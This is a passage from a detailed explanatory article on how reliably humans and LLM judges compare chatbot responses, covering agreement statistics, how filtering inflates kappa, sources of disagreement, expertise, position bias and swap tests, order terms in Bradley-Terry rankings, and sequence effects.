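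In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the safety ones. An evaluator choosing overall between a detailed answer to a dangerous question and a polite refusal has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for helpfulness. With two criteria, most people can say that the detailed answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer. Part of the gain in agreement comes from leaving the trade-off between helpfulness and safety to the developers, who make it during training.

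The way evaluators use a scale can also affect weighted kappa. In Wang and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.896 for general English prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. The difference seems to come almost entirely from how strong the evaluators' verdicts were, rather than from lower reliability among the multilingual evaluators. The multilingual evaluators, who worked for a different company, more often called a response "slightly better". The general evaluators gave stronger verdicts, which raise the disagreement expected by chance and therefore kappa. The average squared gap between two evaluators, estimated from the reported spreads, was roughly 0.9 in both groups.

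### How filtering raises agreement

The largest increase in the table comes from removing answers, without any new judging. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's evaluators reached a weighted kappa of 0.489 on their raw answers. Keeping the three closest answers for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs whose answers were still too far apart raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose answers averaged zero raised it to 0.878.

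Keeping only the closest answers can produce agreement even when evaluators choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three will pick the same one, so the three closest answers will always be identical and kappa will be 1. NVIDIA's six-point scale and smaller panels make this effect weaker, but filtering still inflates agreement. The filtered figure shows how consistent the remaining data are, which is useful for training a reward model but misleading as a measure of how much people agree about chatbot responses. The raw figure is the one that indicates how far another evaluator would agree.

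HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in which evaluators rated each response separately, shows a similar gap. Its published kappa for helpfulness was 0.791. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that the publishers had removed, compared evaluators by the difference between their two scores, and got 0.389. Some of the drop comes from subtracting one noisy score from another rather than from restoring the pairs.

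The TASTE researchers also filtered their comparisons, but they checked the labels against people whose answers had played no part in the selection. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed them in two separate pairs and revised their scores. A comparison entered the benchmark only if one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. To test it, Baig and colleagues checked which proposal the other pair had scored higher.

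These outside scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of 85 pairs (95% interval roughly 68 to 86%). The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The two scores in a pair also often came from different people, one of whom might be stricter than the other. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement when one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures apply only to comparisons that someone found clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

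### What evaluators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain disagreements instead of removing them. They counted a pair of responses as disputed if evaluators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. Evaluators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They strongly preferred different responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

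The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of cause | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
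| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user, for example, told the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a type of database software. In one response, the model described itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed the prompt where a user would type commands. Someone who wanted a simulation would prefer the second, but the request allows either. Another user asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace and got answers of 356 and 53 words, both of which are acceptable lengths.

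Zhang and colleagues conclude from such cases that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from evaluators' mistakes. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second. The "error" category covers mistakes in the responses, which one evaluator may notice and another miss. No category covers evaluators who skimmed a paragraph or clicked the wrong button, and reading the two responses wouldn't reveal these mistakes. Two responses also nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reasonable cause of disagreement will usually find one. Sorting pairs on which everyone agreed into the same categories would show how often these differences occur without causing disagreement. The categories also leave room for judgment. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

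The share of disputed pairs is also weak evidence of real differences, because random slips produce many disputes. If four evaluators share the same preferences but each picks the less favoured response one time in ten, at least one of them will dissent on 34% of pairs. If they slip one time in five, which corresponds to the 68% self-agreement that participants showed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the share is 59%. Requiring that somebody feel strongly would remove some of these cases. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as slips, so the 11% and 15% are better evidence of real differences than the larger figures.

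Baig and colleagues could examine the causes of disagreement more directly because they had recordings of researchers explaining their scores to each other. A language model sorted the transcripts. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 5% resulted from unclear rules about how far a proposal should answer its prompt. In 21%, researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently.

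In the largest group, at 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings or how future AI systems would behave. This group fits neither "mistake" nor "taste", because at least one of the researchers must be wrong but nobody can yet show who.

The tight schedule may explain how much the researchers misread. They had 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce the misreadings, but it is unlikely to settle questions about how future AI systems will behave.

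### Noise to average out, or information to keep

Combining several evaluators' answers into one label treats disagreement as noise. A majority vote removes independent mistakes, but also minority opinions. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favoured one response even where evaluators disagreed, and they want models to learn how evaluators were divided as well.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that how to treat disagreement between evaluators depends on the task. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one correct answer, which disagreement obscures. To identify sexist or political language, however, people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their disagreement should stay in the data. Other tasks, such as saying what a picture shows, fall in between because they are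 well defined but include some ambiguous cases. Kraus and Kroll add that people also give careless answers on subjective tasks, so not every response should be kept.

Comparing chatbot responses often involves both questions of fact and matters of opinion. In NVIDIA's example about Euro 2024, Spain's victory is a fact, but how much to penalize a response for getting the date wrong is a matter of opinion. Labelling the whole task "objective" or "subjective" doesn't help with such a pair, so researchers need some way to tell which kind of disagreement they have.

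Vote counts can't show whether individual evaluators are inconsistent or whether they consistently disagree with one another. If 70% of answers favour Response A and 30% favour Response B, every evaluator might pick A seven times out of ten, or 70% of evaluators might always pick A while the other 30% always pick B. In both cases, two different evaluators chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a larger group won't change the figure.

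Repeating the question does separate the two cases. Evaluators who all lean towards A will agree with their own earlier answers 58% of the time, and evaluators with fixed opinions will do so 100% of the time. In general, if p is an evaluator's probability of picking A and answers are independent,

self-agreement − agreement between evaluators = 2 × (variance of p across evaluators)

A gap near zero means evaluators resemble one another and their disagreement is mostly noise, so averaging is appropriate. A large gap means they have stable differences that averaging would hide. Researchers rarely have both figures for the same items and the same kind of evaluator, which the comparison requires.

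A stable difference between evaluators may still come from a mistake that one of them keeps making, such as never checking dates. Giving evaluators the missing information and asking again helps separate mistakes from differences in taste, because only people who made a mistake should change their answers. The MT-Bench researchers came close to such a test when they showed evaluators GPT-4's judgment in cases where the two disagreed. Evaluators called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something. Others may have deferred to a fluent argument, which is plausible given Wu's experiment. To check, a control group could read an equally fluent argument against a choice that GPT-4 shared. If just as many people changed their minds, the 34% would reflect persuasion rather than corrected mistakes.

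Real differences in taste should also persist from one item to the next. A person who prefers the 53-word answer about necklaces should tend to prefer short answers elsewhere, whereas a misclick would not help predict that person's other choices. Kraus and Kroll likewise expect disagreement about whether a sentence counts as religious speech to vary with evaluators' background and region.

Researchers who keep the disagreement in their results still have to make a decision. In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, 80 people judged whether questions for a workplace chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer. Krippendorff's alpha was just 0.21, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which two automatic filters disagreed. The spread of answers showed how contested the choice was, but the chatbot could use only one filter. So they averaged the answers, found that people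 leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter filter.

### Crowd workers and experts

If disagreement came mainly from carelessness or ignorance, hiring better evaluators should reduce it. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) made an influential argument for doing so in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar text, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details about the tasks given to these workers.

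Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers and English teachers rate stories. Gehrmann and colleagues summarize the result as showing that only experts, such as the teachers, could distinguish human writing from that of 2021 models. Crowd workers' ratings improved when they saw a generated text alongside a human-written one, which Karpinska and colleagues attribute to having something to calibrate against. Part of the problem was therefore the task, since a worker who sees one story at a time has to guess what a "4 out of 5" looks like. Current models write much better, so the teachers' advantage may not have lasted.

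*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how chatbot developers, crowd workers with good track records and two groups of students judged conversations with four chatbots on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The developers agreed with one another best on most qualities. For overall quality in pairwise comparisons, their alpha was 1.00, against 0.47 for the crowd workers and −0.15 for students who had not taken part in the conversations. But there were only three developers, all from one university project, and the 1.00 is based on 11 comparisons that two people judged.

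The developers also saw larger differences between the four bots than any other group did. Their agreement with crowd workers on overall quality, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for ratings and 0.22 for pairwise comparisons. The three developers build chatbots together, and they may agree with one another because they notice more or because they have learned to care about the same things. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to learn what ordinary users would think.

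In more recent data, experts don't generally agree with one another more than other evaluators do. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, evaluators of science questions needed a relevant degree and evaluators of code needed work experience in software. Their weighted kappas were 0.894 and 0.897, compared with 0.896 for general evaluators. The groups judged different material, and all three figures come from filtered data, so they could hide a real difference. The researchers in TASTE had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and before filtering they agreed no more often than chance. Experts have an advantage where there are facts to know, such as whether code will run. On questions that experts themselves consider open, expertise may only give them better-informed reasons to disagree.

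### Higher agreement and validity

Kraus and Kroll retell an extreme case in which strict rules raised agreement but reduced validity. Researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by how violent they were. They concentrated on getting high agreement and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime action series, which few viewers would have done. Clear instructions and practice rounds are more likely to improve validity when they clear up a misunderstanding of the task than when they replace a familiar idea with a list of rules.

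Discussion has a similar weakness, because two people can talk each other into the same mistake. TASTE guards against this by comparing each researcher with people from the other discussion. On that measure, discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement rose only among judgments held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that gain could be due to chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement further, to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons between proposals written for the same prompt. Those comparisons may well be more valid, since clear differences in quality are easier to see, but they exclude the close decisions for which someone would most want expert advice.

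NVIDIA's researchers offer some evidence that cleaner labels produce better reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60% on a test that requires telling good responses from great ones, while a model of the same size trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and evaluators, so the gap may not be due to filtering the labels. Wang and colleagues later pointed out that GPT-4 had supplied some of the test's correct answers, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

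A better check uses something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For code, researchers can run the program. For TASTE's proposals, they could carry out a random sample of the research and see whether the proposals the experts preferred produced more useful results. This would be slow and expensive, and people would still have to judge which results were useful. But it would test the experts' expectations about what works, the largest single source of their disagreements.

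## The effect of which response is shown first

Position can influence people's choices without their knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair far more often than the others. According to a lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked directly.

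Like the participants in Wu's choice blindness experiment, these people gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. Asking evaluators whether position affected them is therefore not much use, so researchers have to reorder the responses and see whether the choices change.

Because the stockings were identical, quality can't explain which one people chose, so a position effect is easy to see. But someone who must pick one of four identical things has to break the tie somehow, and taking the one on the right does no harm. The study doesn't show how often position outweighs a real difference in quality.

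The favoured position also varies from task to task. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments in which people preferred the middle item when choosing among, for example, highlighter pens, chairs or packs of chewing gum. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines one at a time and found a large advantage for the first. These results give no firm basis for predicting which of two chatbot responses an evaluator will favour.

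### The swap test

In a swap test, an evaluator judges the same pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. An evaluator who picks Response A both times has followed the text. If they instead pick whichever response is shown first each time, their verdict switches from one response to the other.

A flip doesn't prove position bias, since an inconsistent evaluator would flip some verdicts even if position had no effect. To separate bias from noise, suppose an evaluator chooses A with probability p + b when A comes first and p − b when A comes second. The number b is the advantage of coming first, and it is negative if the evaluator favours the second slot. If the two judgments are independent,

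P(first slot both times) = (p + b)(1 − p + b)

P(second slot both times) = (1 − p − b)(p − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2b. Noise produces both kinds of flip equally often, so it cancels out.

If p = 0.55 and b = 0.05, the evaluator chooses A 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. They pick the first slot both times in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of tests and the second slot both times in 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. The difference is 10 points, which is 2b.

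The total flip rate in this example is 50%. Without position bias it would have been 49.5%, because an evaluator with p = 0.55 chooses almost at random. In general the flip rate is 2p(1 − p) + 2b², and the second term is tiny unless the bias is large. Researchers can therefore learn little about position bias from a high flip rate until they split the flips by direction.

The difference between the two kinds of flip equals 2b even if the judgments aren't independent, because it is the first slot's share of all choices minus the second slot's share. In the example, those shares are 55% and 45%. Memory is still a problem because it changes the second judgment. If evaluators recognize a quarter of the pairs and repeat their earlier answer, the difference shrinks by a quarter, so the bias looks smaller than it is.

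The test also needs a lot of data. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around a 10-point difference is about 14 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. With 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to about 4 points either way.

### A human result below the chance level

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran swap tests on people as well as on the language models of the time. They had 75 crowd workers each judge 15 pairs of model answers in both orders. They then calculated how often each evaluator chose the answer shown first both times, and how often the answer shown second.

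Koo and colleagues report an order bias of 0.20 for the human evaluators and conclude that people also show biases, though smaller on average than those of language models. But an evaluator who chooses at random will pick the first slot both times in a quarter of tests, and the second slot both times in another quarter. Their simulation of random choice gave 0.24 and 0.25. The human figure is lower than either, so it doesn't by itself show any bias. An evaluator with no position bias who picks their favoured response 72% of the time would also score 0.20 for each slot.

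A score below the chance level does not rule out bias either. GPT-4 picked the first slot both times in 17% of tests, also below chance, but it picked the second slot both times in only 6%. The 11-point difference implies a bias towards the first slot, with b at about 0.055. For the human evaluators, Koo and colleagues published only the "worst performance", 0.20, which is presumably the larger of the two rates. Their b could therefore be anywhere from zero (no bias on average), if the other rate was also 0.20, to 0.10, if the other rate was zero.

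The setup may also have reduced the effect. Workers saw both versions of a pair within one task of 30 questions, so some may have recognized the texts. All 30 pairs answered the same question, which made it easier to remember what a good answer contained.

### Larger sets of human judgments

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that position bias can be small. Native speakers of ten Indian languages used their phones to compare responses from 30 models, and could call a tie. The researchers repeated about 1,970 pairs, a tenth of the total, with the order of the responses reversed. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

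Fewer than 10% of verdicts changed, so the average b was at most 0.05, even if every change had favoured the same slot. It was probably much smaller. Each model appeared equally often as Response A and Response B, and Watts and colleagues found no particular preference for either slot.

However, the comparisons were often easy. The models ranged from GPT-4o to early open models that had little training in these languages and came last in all of them. Position should matter least when one response is fluent and the other is barely readable. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers normally used their majority vote as the verdict. If they did so here, the figure describes three people's combined answer, which is more stable than one person's.

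NVIDIA's datasets contain harder comparisons but no swap test. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the combined label favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, with the rest averaging zero. Most of this 5.1-point difference came from close calls, since Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%. The researchers suggest that evaluators may have given more weight to the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

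Evaluators also gave each response its own helpfulness rating, and these ratings favored the second response too. Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. These ratings are not independent evidence that the second responses were better, because the same people gave them, with both responses in front of them, just before stating a preference. Anything that made the second response more impressive could have raised its rating too. Swapping the order in a sample of the pairs would have shown whether the order affected the results, and so would checking whether each model did better in second place than in first.

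For the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues report low position bias because the average preference within each subset was small compared with the spread of the answers. But the subsets lean in different directions (negative numbers favour Response 1):

| Subset | Pairs | Average preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 0.001 to 0.059 |
| Science | 4,918 | 0.023 | −0.034 to 0.080 |
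| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | −0.168 to −0.088 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 0.005 to 0.079 |

The intervals are calculated from the published spreads and treat the pairs as independent. The lean towards Response 1 in the code subset is far too large to be chance, and about twice the size of the opposite lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the average was 0.065. Here too, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the models may not have been evenly distributed between the two positions. This may be a more likely cause than order bias, because the same company managed the general and code evaluators, and a simple habit of preferring the first or second response should have pushed both subsets the same way. But programmers may read differently from other people, for instance by stopping at the first program that looks right.

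### Top and bottom in Copilot Arena

Programmers choosing between code completions as they worked showed the largest position effect in human choices. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that offers two completions of the user's code, one above the other. Tab inserts the top one, and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one. The researchers counted each insertion as a vote and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

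Chi and colleagues randomized the order of the completions, and users chose the top one 86% of the time. Better models could have been on top more often only by chance, so this result is much easier to interpret than the imbalances between positions in NVIDIA's data. With random order, the first slot's share of the votes is one half plus b, so b is about 0.36.

The cause is less clear, because the top completion was also easier to accept. Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. People took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion, which is too long for a reflex but doesn't show that they read both. Those who chose the bottom one took nine seconds, and they took longer when the two completions were similar, as people do when they compare closely. Similarity made no such difference when people chose the top one. Many users probably read the top completion,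 found it good enough and carried on.

This is sensible for a programmer, who wants to finish the code rather than rate models, but it means that many of the votes aren't comparisons. The effect should be much smaller in tasks where people are paid to read both responses and neither is easier to select, as the results from *PARIKSHA* suggest.

### The order of the answer options

The order of the answer options on the form could also affect which one people choose. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by changing the instructions for labelling texts. One change reversed the list of permitted labels, so that a scale running from low to high ran from high to low. Groups of ten people labelled each text under each version of the instructions, for either offensiveness or emotion. Five open language models did the same tasks.

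Reversing the labels changed the distribution of people's answers less than it changed the distribution of the models' answers. Replacing the labels with other words or another format clearly changed both. The first result is reassuring for rating tasks, where evaluators usually know what they want to answer before they look for it on the form. It doesn't apply to the order of two responses, because reading one text can affect how a person reads the next, and reversing a scale doesn't have this effect. Different people worked under each version, so the study can detect a shift in the group's answers but not how many individuals would have changed theirs.

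### Position bias in LLM judges

Researchers have tested LLM judges for position bias far more thoroughly than human evaluators, since a model can judge every pair in both orders at little cost. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length because the judges otherwise tended to prefer the longer one. Each judge had to name a winner for 1,200 pairs in both orders. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after them.

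Verdicts flipped in 24% to 53% of pairs. The last column of this table applies the formula from the swap test, with positive numbers for a lean towards the first slot:

| Judge | Article placed | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Verdicts flipped | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | −0.092 |
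| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | −0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | −0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −0.005 |

GPT-OSS-120b flipped about a quarter of its verdicts in both layouts, but the flip rate alone doesn't show the direction of the flips. The model leaned towards the first summary when the article came first, whereas with the article last, its flips went almost equally in both directions and the average bias was close to zero.

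The direction of the bias depended mostly on the layout. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Three of the four judges switched from favouring the first summary to favouring the second when the article moved to the end. A correction that works for one layout may therefore make the bias worse in another.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. This may well be right, since all the summaries were close paraphrases of one another. For the same reason, the flip rates are probably higher than they would be for responses of clearly different quality. In *PARIKSHA*, GPT-4 judged the same pairs as the human evaluators and was also more than 90% consistent when the order was swapped. The judges in the table are all models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

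Allowing ties doesn't reliably reduce the effect of order. When the judges could also answer "Equal", the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order rose in six of the eight settings, mainly because judges declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", but with the article first, its share of changed verdicts still rose from 53% to 70%.

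Zarei and colleagues got more consistent verdicts when they also had judges assess four criteria separately and write an analysis before choosing. Adding a tie option and a written analysis reduced changed verdicts by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. But much of this gain came from judges declining to choose. They answered "Equal" in both orders at least half of the time and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29% of cases.

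Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found similar problems with order when 13 automated judges predicted which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68% of the time when it picked the same code in both orders, but 56% overall. Two of the 13 judges were reward models whose scores don't depend on order, so they had no such gap.

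The human answers in that test may be part of the problem. The code completions and the developers' choices came from Copilot Arena, where users mostly took the top completion. A judge with no position bias would then disagree with developers who never considered the alternative. Mittal and colleagues had other people judge 30 of the completion pairs again, and the majority agreed with the original developer on 25. This suggests that most of the choices in the sample reflected the code, though with only 30 pairs the true rate of agreement could be from about 66% to 93%.

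It is unclear whether people or LLM judges have the stronger position bias. Koo and colleagues found more bias in most models than in people, but those models are long out of date and their result for people is ambiguous. Watts and colleagues found little in either. Zarei and colleagues' summaries would be a good test for people, because the choices are close, but the study had no human evaluators.

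### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

A ranking can correct for position if the researcher knows which response came first. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores, has no term for order, but statisticians added one in the 1970s:

logit P(first wins) = β_i − β_j + γ

Here β_i is the score of the model in the first slot, β_j is the score of the model in the second, and logit P means log(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. The order term γ is positive if evaluators favour the first slot. It has the same role as b in the swap test but shifts the log-odds, so it changes the probabilities most when two models are evenly matched and very little when one nearly always wins.

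With γ = 0.2, the response shown first will win 55% of contests between two equally good models. If one model's response is shown first 70% of the time, that model will win 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52% of the contests. In a ranking without an order term, this would appear as a real advantage. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, 52% corresponds to a lead of 14 points, twice the gap between the top two models in the November 2026 ranking by IT之家.

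To estimate γ, the researcher needs comparisons in which order and quality don't always go together. If there are only two models and one always comes first, a high win rate could be due to either. Showing the pair in both orders solves this, but Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that it isn't always necessary. Suppose that A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Adding up the three log-odds gives

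(β_A − β_B + γ) + (β_B − β_C + γ) + (β_C − β_A + γ) = 3γ

The scores cancel, leaving only the order effect. If the model shown first wins 55% of the contests in all three pairings, an order effect of 0.2 explains the result. Scores alone can't, because A would have to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

Cai and colleagues applied the model to 21 LLM judges, each with its own order term. In one test, they took five judges that were sensitive to order and swapped the order in only 5% of the comparisons, which made the effects of position and quality hard to separate. Rankings with order terms still predicted people's choices about as well as before, but a simple ranking that ignored order predicted them markedly worse.

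However, they didn't include an order term for the people. Human choices were the target the LLM judges had to match, so any position bias in those choices would have become part of the target.

A single γ also assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. This assumption can fail, as it did for summaries, where moving the article reversed the bias. A researcher who changes the layout during a project would need a separate order term for each layout.

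### Random order and paired swaps

Randomizing the order is the simplest way to keep either model from getting a systematic advantage. If each model comes first about half of the time, two equally good models will each win about half of their contests, whatever the value of γ. Watts and colleagues showed each model equally often in both positions, which removes the imbalances that chance would leave. Random order also lets researchers measure the average size of the bias, because the response shown first would win 50% of contests if there were no bias.

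But random order doesn't recover the information that position bias destroys. An 86% share for the top completion in Copilot Arena corresponds to a γ of about 1.8. At that γ, a model that would win 62% of its contests against another without position bias will win 91% when it is on top and 21% when it is at the bottom. With random order, it will win 56% on average, so the better model still comes out ahead, but its lead over 50% is halved.

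Chi and colleagues fitted their ranking without an order term. Their published scores imply that the best of ten models would beat the worst 55% of the time. With an order term of 1.8, the same votes would imply about 61%. Order bias shrinks the measured gap between models more if many users never looked at the bottom completion. The top completion could also get 86% of votes if 72% of votes went to it regardless of its content and the rest were free of position bias. A model that would win 62% of unbiased votes would then win 53% of all votes.

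Random order also doesn't correct individual labels. In a large set of votes, errors in favour of the first slot hurt every model equally, but each error remains in the data as a wrong label for a particular pair. These errors matter to anyone who wants to know which of two responses people prefer, or who trains a reward model on the labels. One inexpensive improvement is to show half of each pair's evaluators one order and half the other, so that the position effects roughly cancel within each pair as well as across the dataset.

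Only paired swaps, in which the same evaluator judges a pair in both orders, show whether the order changes that person's verdict. Swapping every pair doubles the number of judgments, so researchers usually swap only a sample. They must also decide what to do with pairs whose verdict changes. Discarding them leaves cleaner labels but removes many of the close calls, as filtering by agreement does. Counting them as ties keeps them in the data, which is reasonable if the evaluator had no clear preference, but hides how many verdicts depended on position.

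Even a swap test can miss a bias that differs from person to person. Suppose that half of the evaluators favour the first slot with b = 0.2 and the other half favour the second slot equally strongly. The two kinds of flip will be equally common, and the average bias will appear to be zero. To detect this, the researcher can compare swapped repeats with hidden repeats in the original order. If the judgments are independent and each order is equally common,

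agreement in the same order − agreement after a swap = 4 × (average of b²)

Squaring removes the sign, so opposite biases add up instead of cancelling. In this example, evaluators would repeat their choice of response 16 percentage points more often when the order stays the same than when it is reversed. With a bias of 0.05, the gap would be only one percentage point, and detecting it would take tens of thousands of repeated judgments.

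## The effect of what the evaluator read before

Evaluators usually judge dozens or hundreds of items in a row, and the earlier items can change how they judge the later ones. Suppose someone scores birthday poems by language models from 0 to 100. An ordinary poem may look worse after a brilliant one than it would have on its own, which is called a contrast effect. Or the evaluator may keep each score close to the last, which is called assimilation, so that the same ordinary poem gets 75 after a 90 but 60 after a 40. Anchoring happens when the evaluator sees a suggested score of 80, perhaps from an LLM judge, and adjusts it too little. Practice and fatigue have slower effects. By the hundredth poem, the evaluator may have become a more expert reader or started to skim.

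Contrast and assimilation push scores in opposite directions, so both can occur in the same data and leave the average unchanged. Evaluators sometimes notice that earlier texts have affected their scores. One evaluator who rated Estonian texts for Gailit and colleagues suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as too objective.

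### The previous score

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured these effects in scores for machine translations. Crowd workers read 100 sentences in a row and used a slider to score how well each translation matched the meaning of a reference. The researchers then fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality + noise

with the average score from at least 15 workers standing in for quality. If the previous sentence has no influence, β₁ is zero. Assimilation or anchoring makes it positive, and contrast makes it negative.

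The effect of a worker's previous score on the next one, β₁, was positive but small, at 0.030, for workers who passed the strictest quality check. For a worker whose scores typically vary by 25 points, a previous score 25 points higher raises the next one by less than a point. Workers who failed the checks had a β₁ of 0.192. Among those who passed, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of the sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on what each part of the scale meant.

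In two tasks with yes-or-no answers about human-written sentences, the effect was reversed. When good workers judged which of two events happened first, β₁ was −0.567 on the log-odds scale. If a worker had just given an answer, the chance of giving it again was 36% where it would otherwise have been 50%. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several answers of one kind the other is due.

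LLM judges show a similar pattern. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise without any sequence effect, because each proposal appears once per batch, and after a weak one is rejected the remaining ones are slightly stronger on average. An analysis therefore has to account for the quality of each proposal. Li and Ding did this and still found that, for all three judges, accepting one proposal made them less likely to accept the next.

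### Suggested scores and marks

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowd workers scored chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100 on both. When workers gave both scores on one screen, the reference raised the average from 58.9 to 72.9. A contrast effect would have lowered the average, since the bots' replies should look worse beside a good one.

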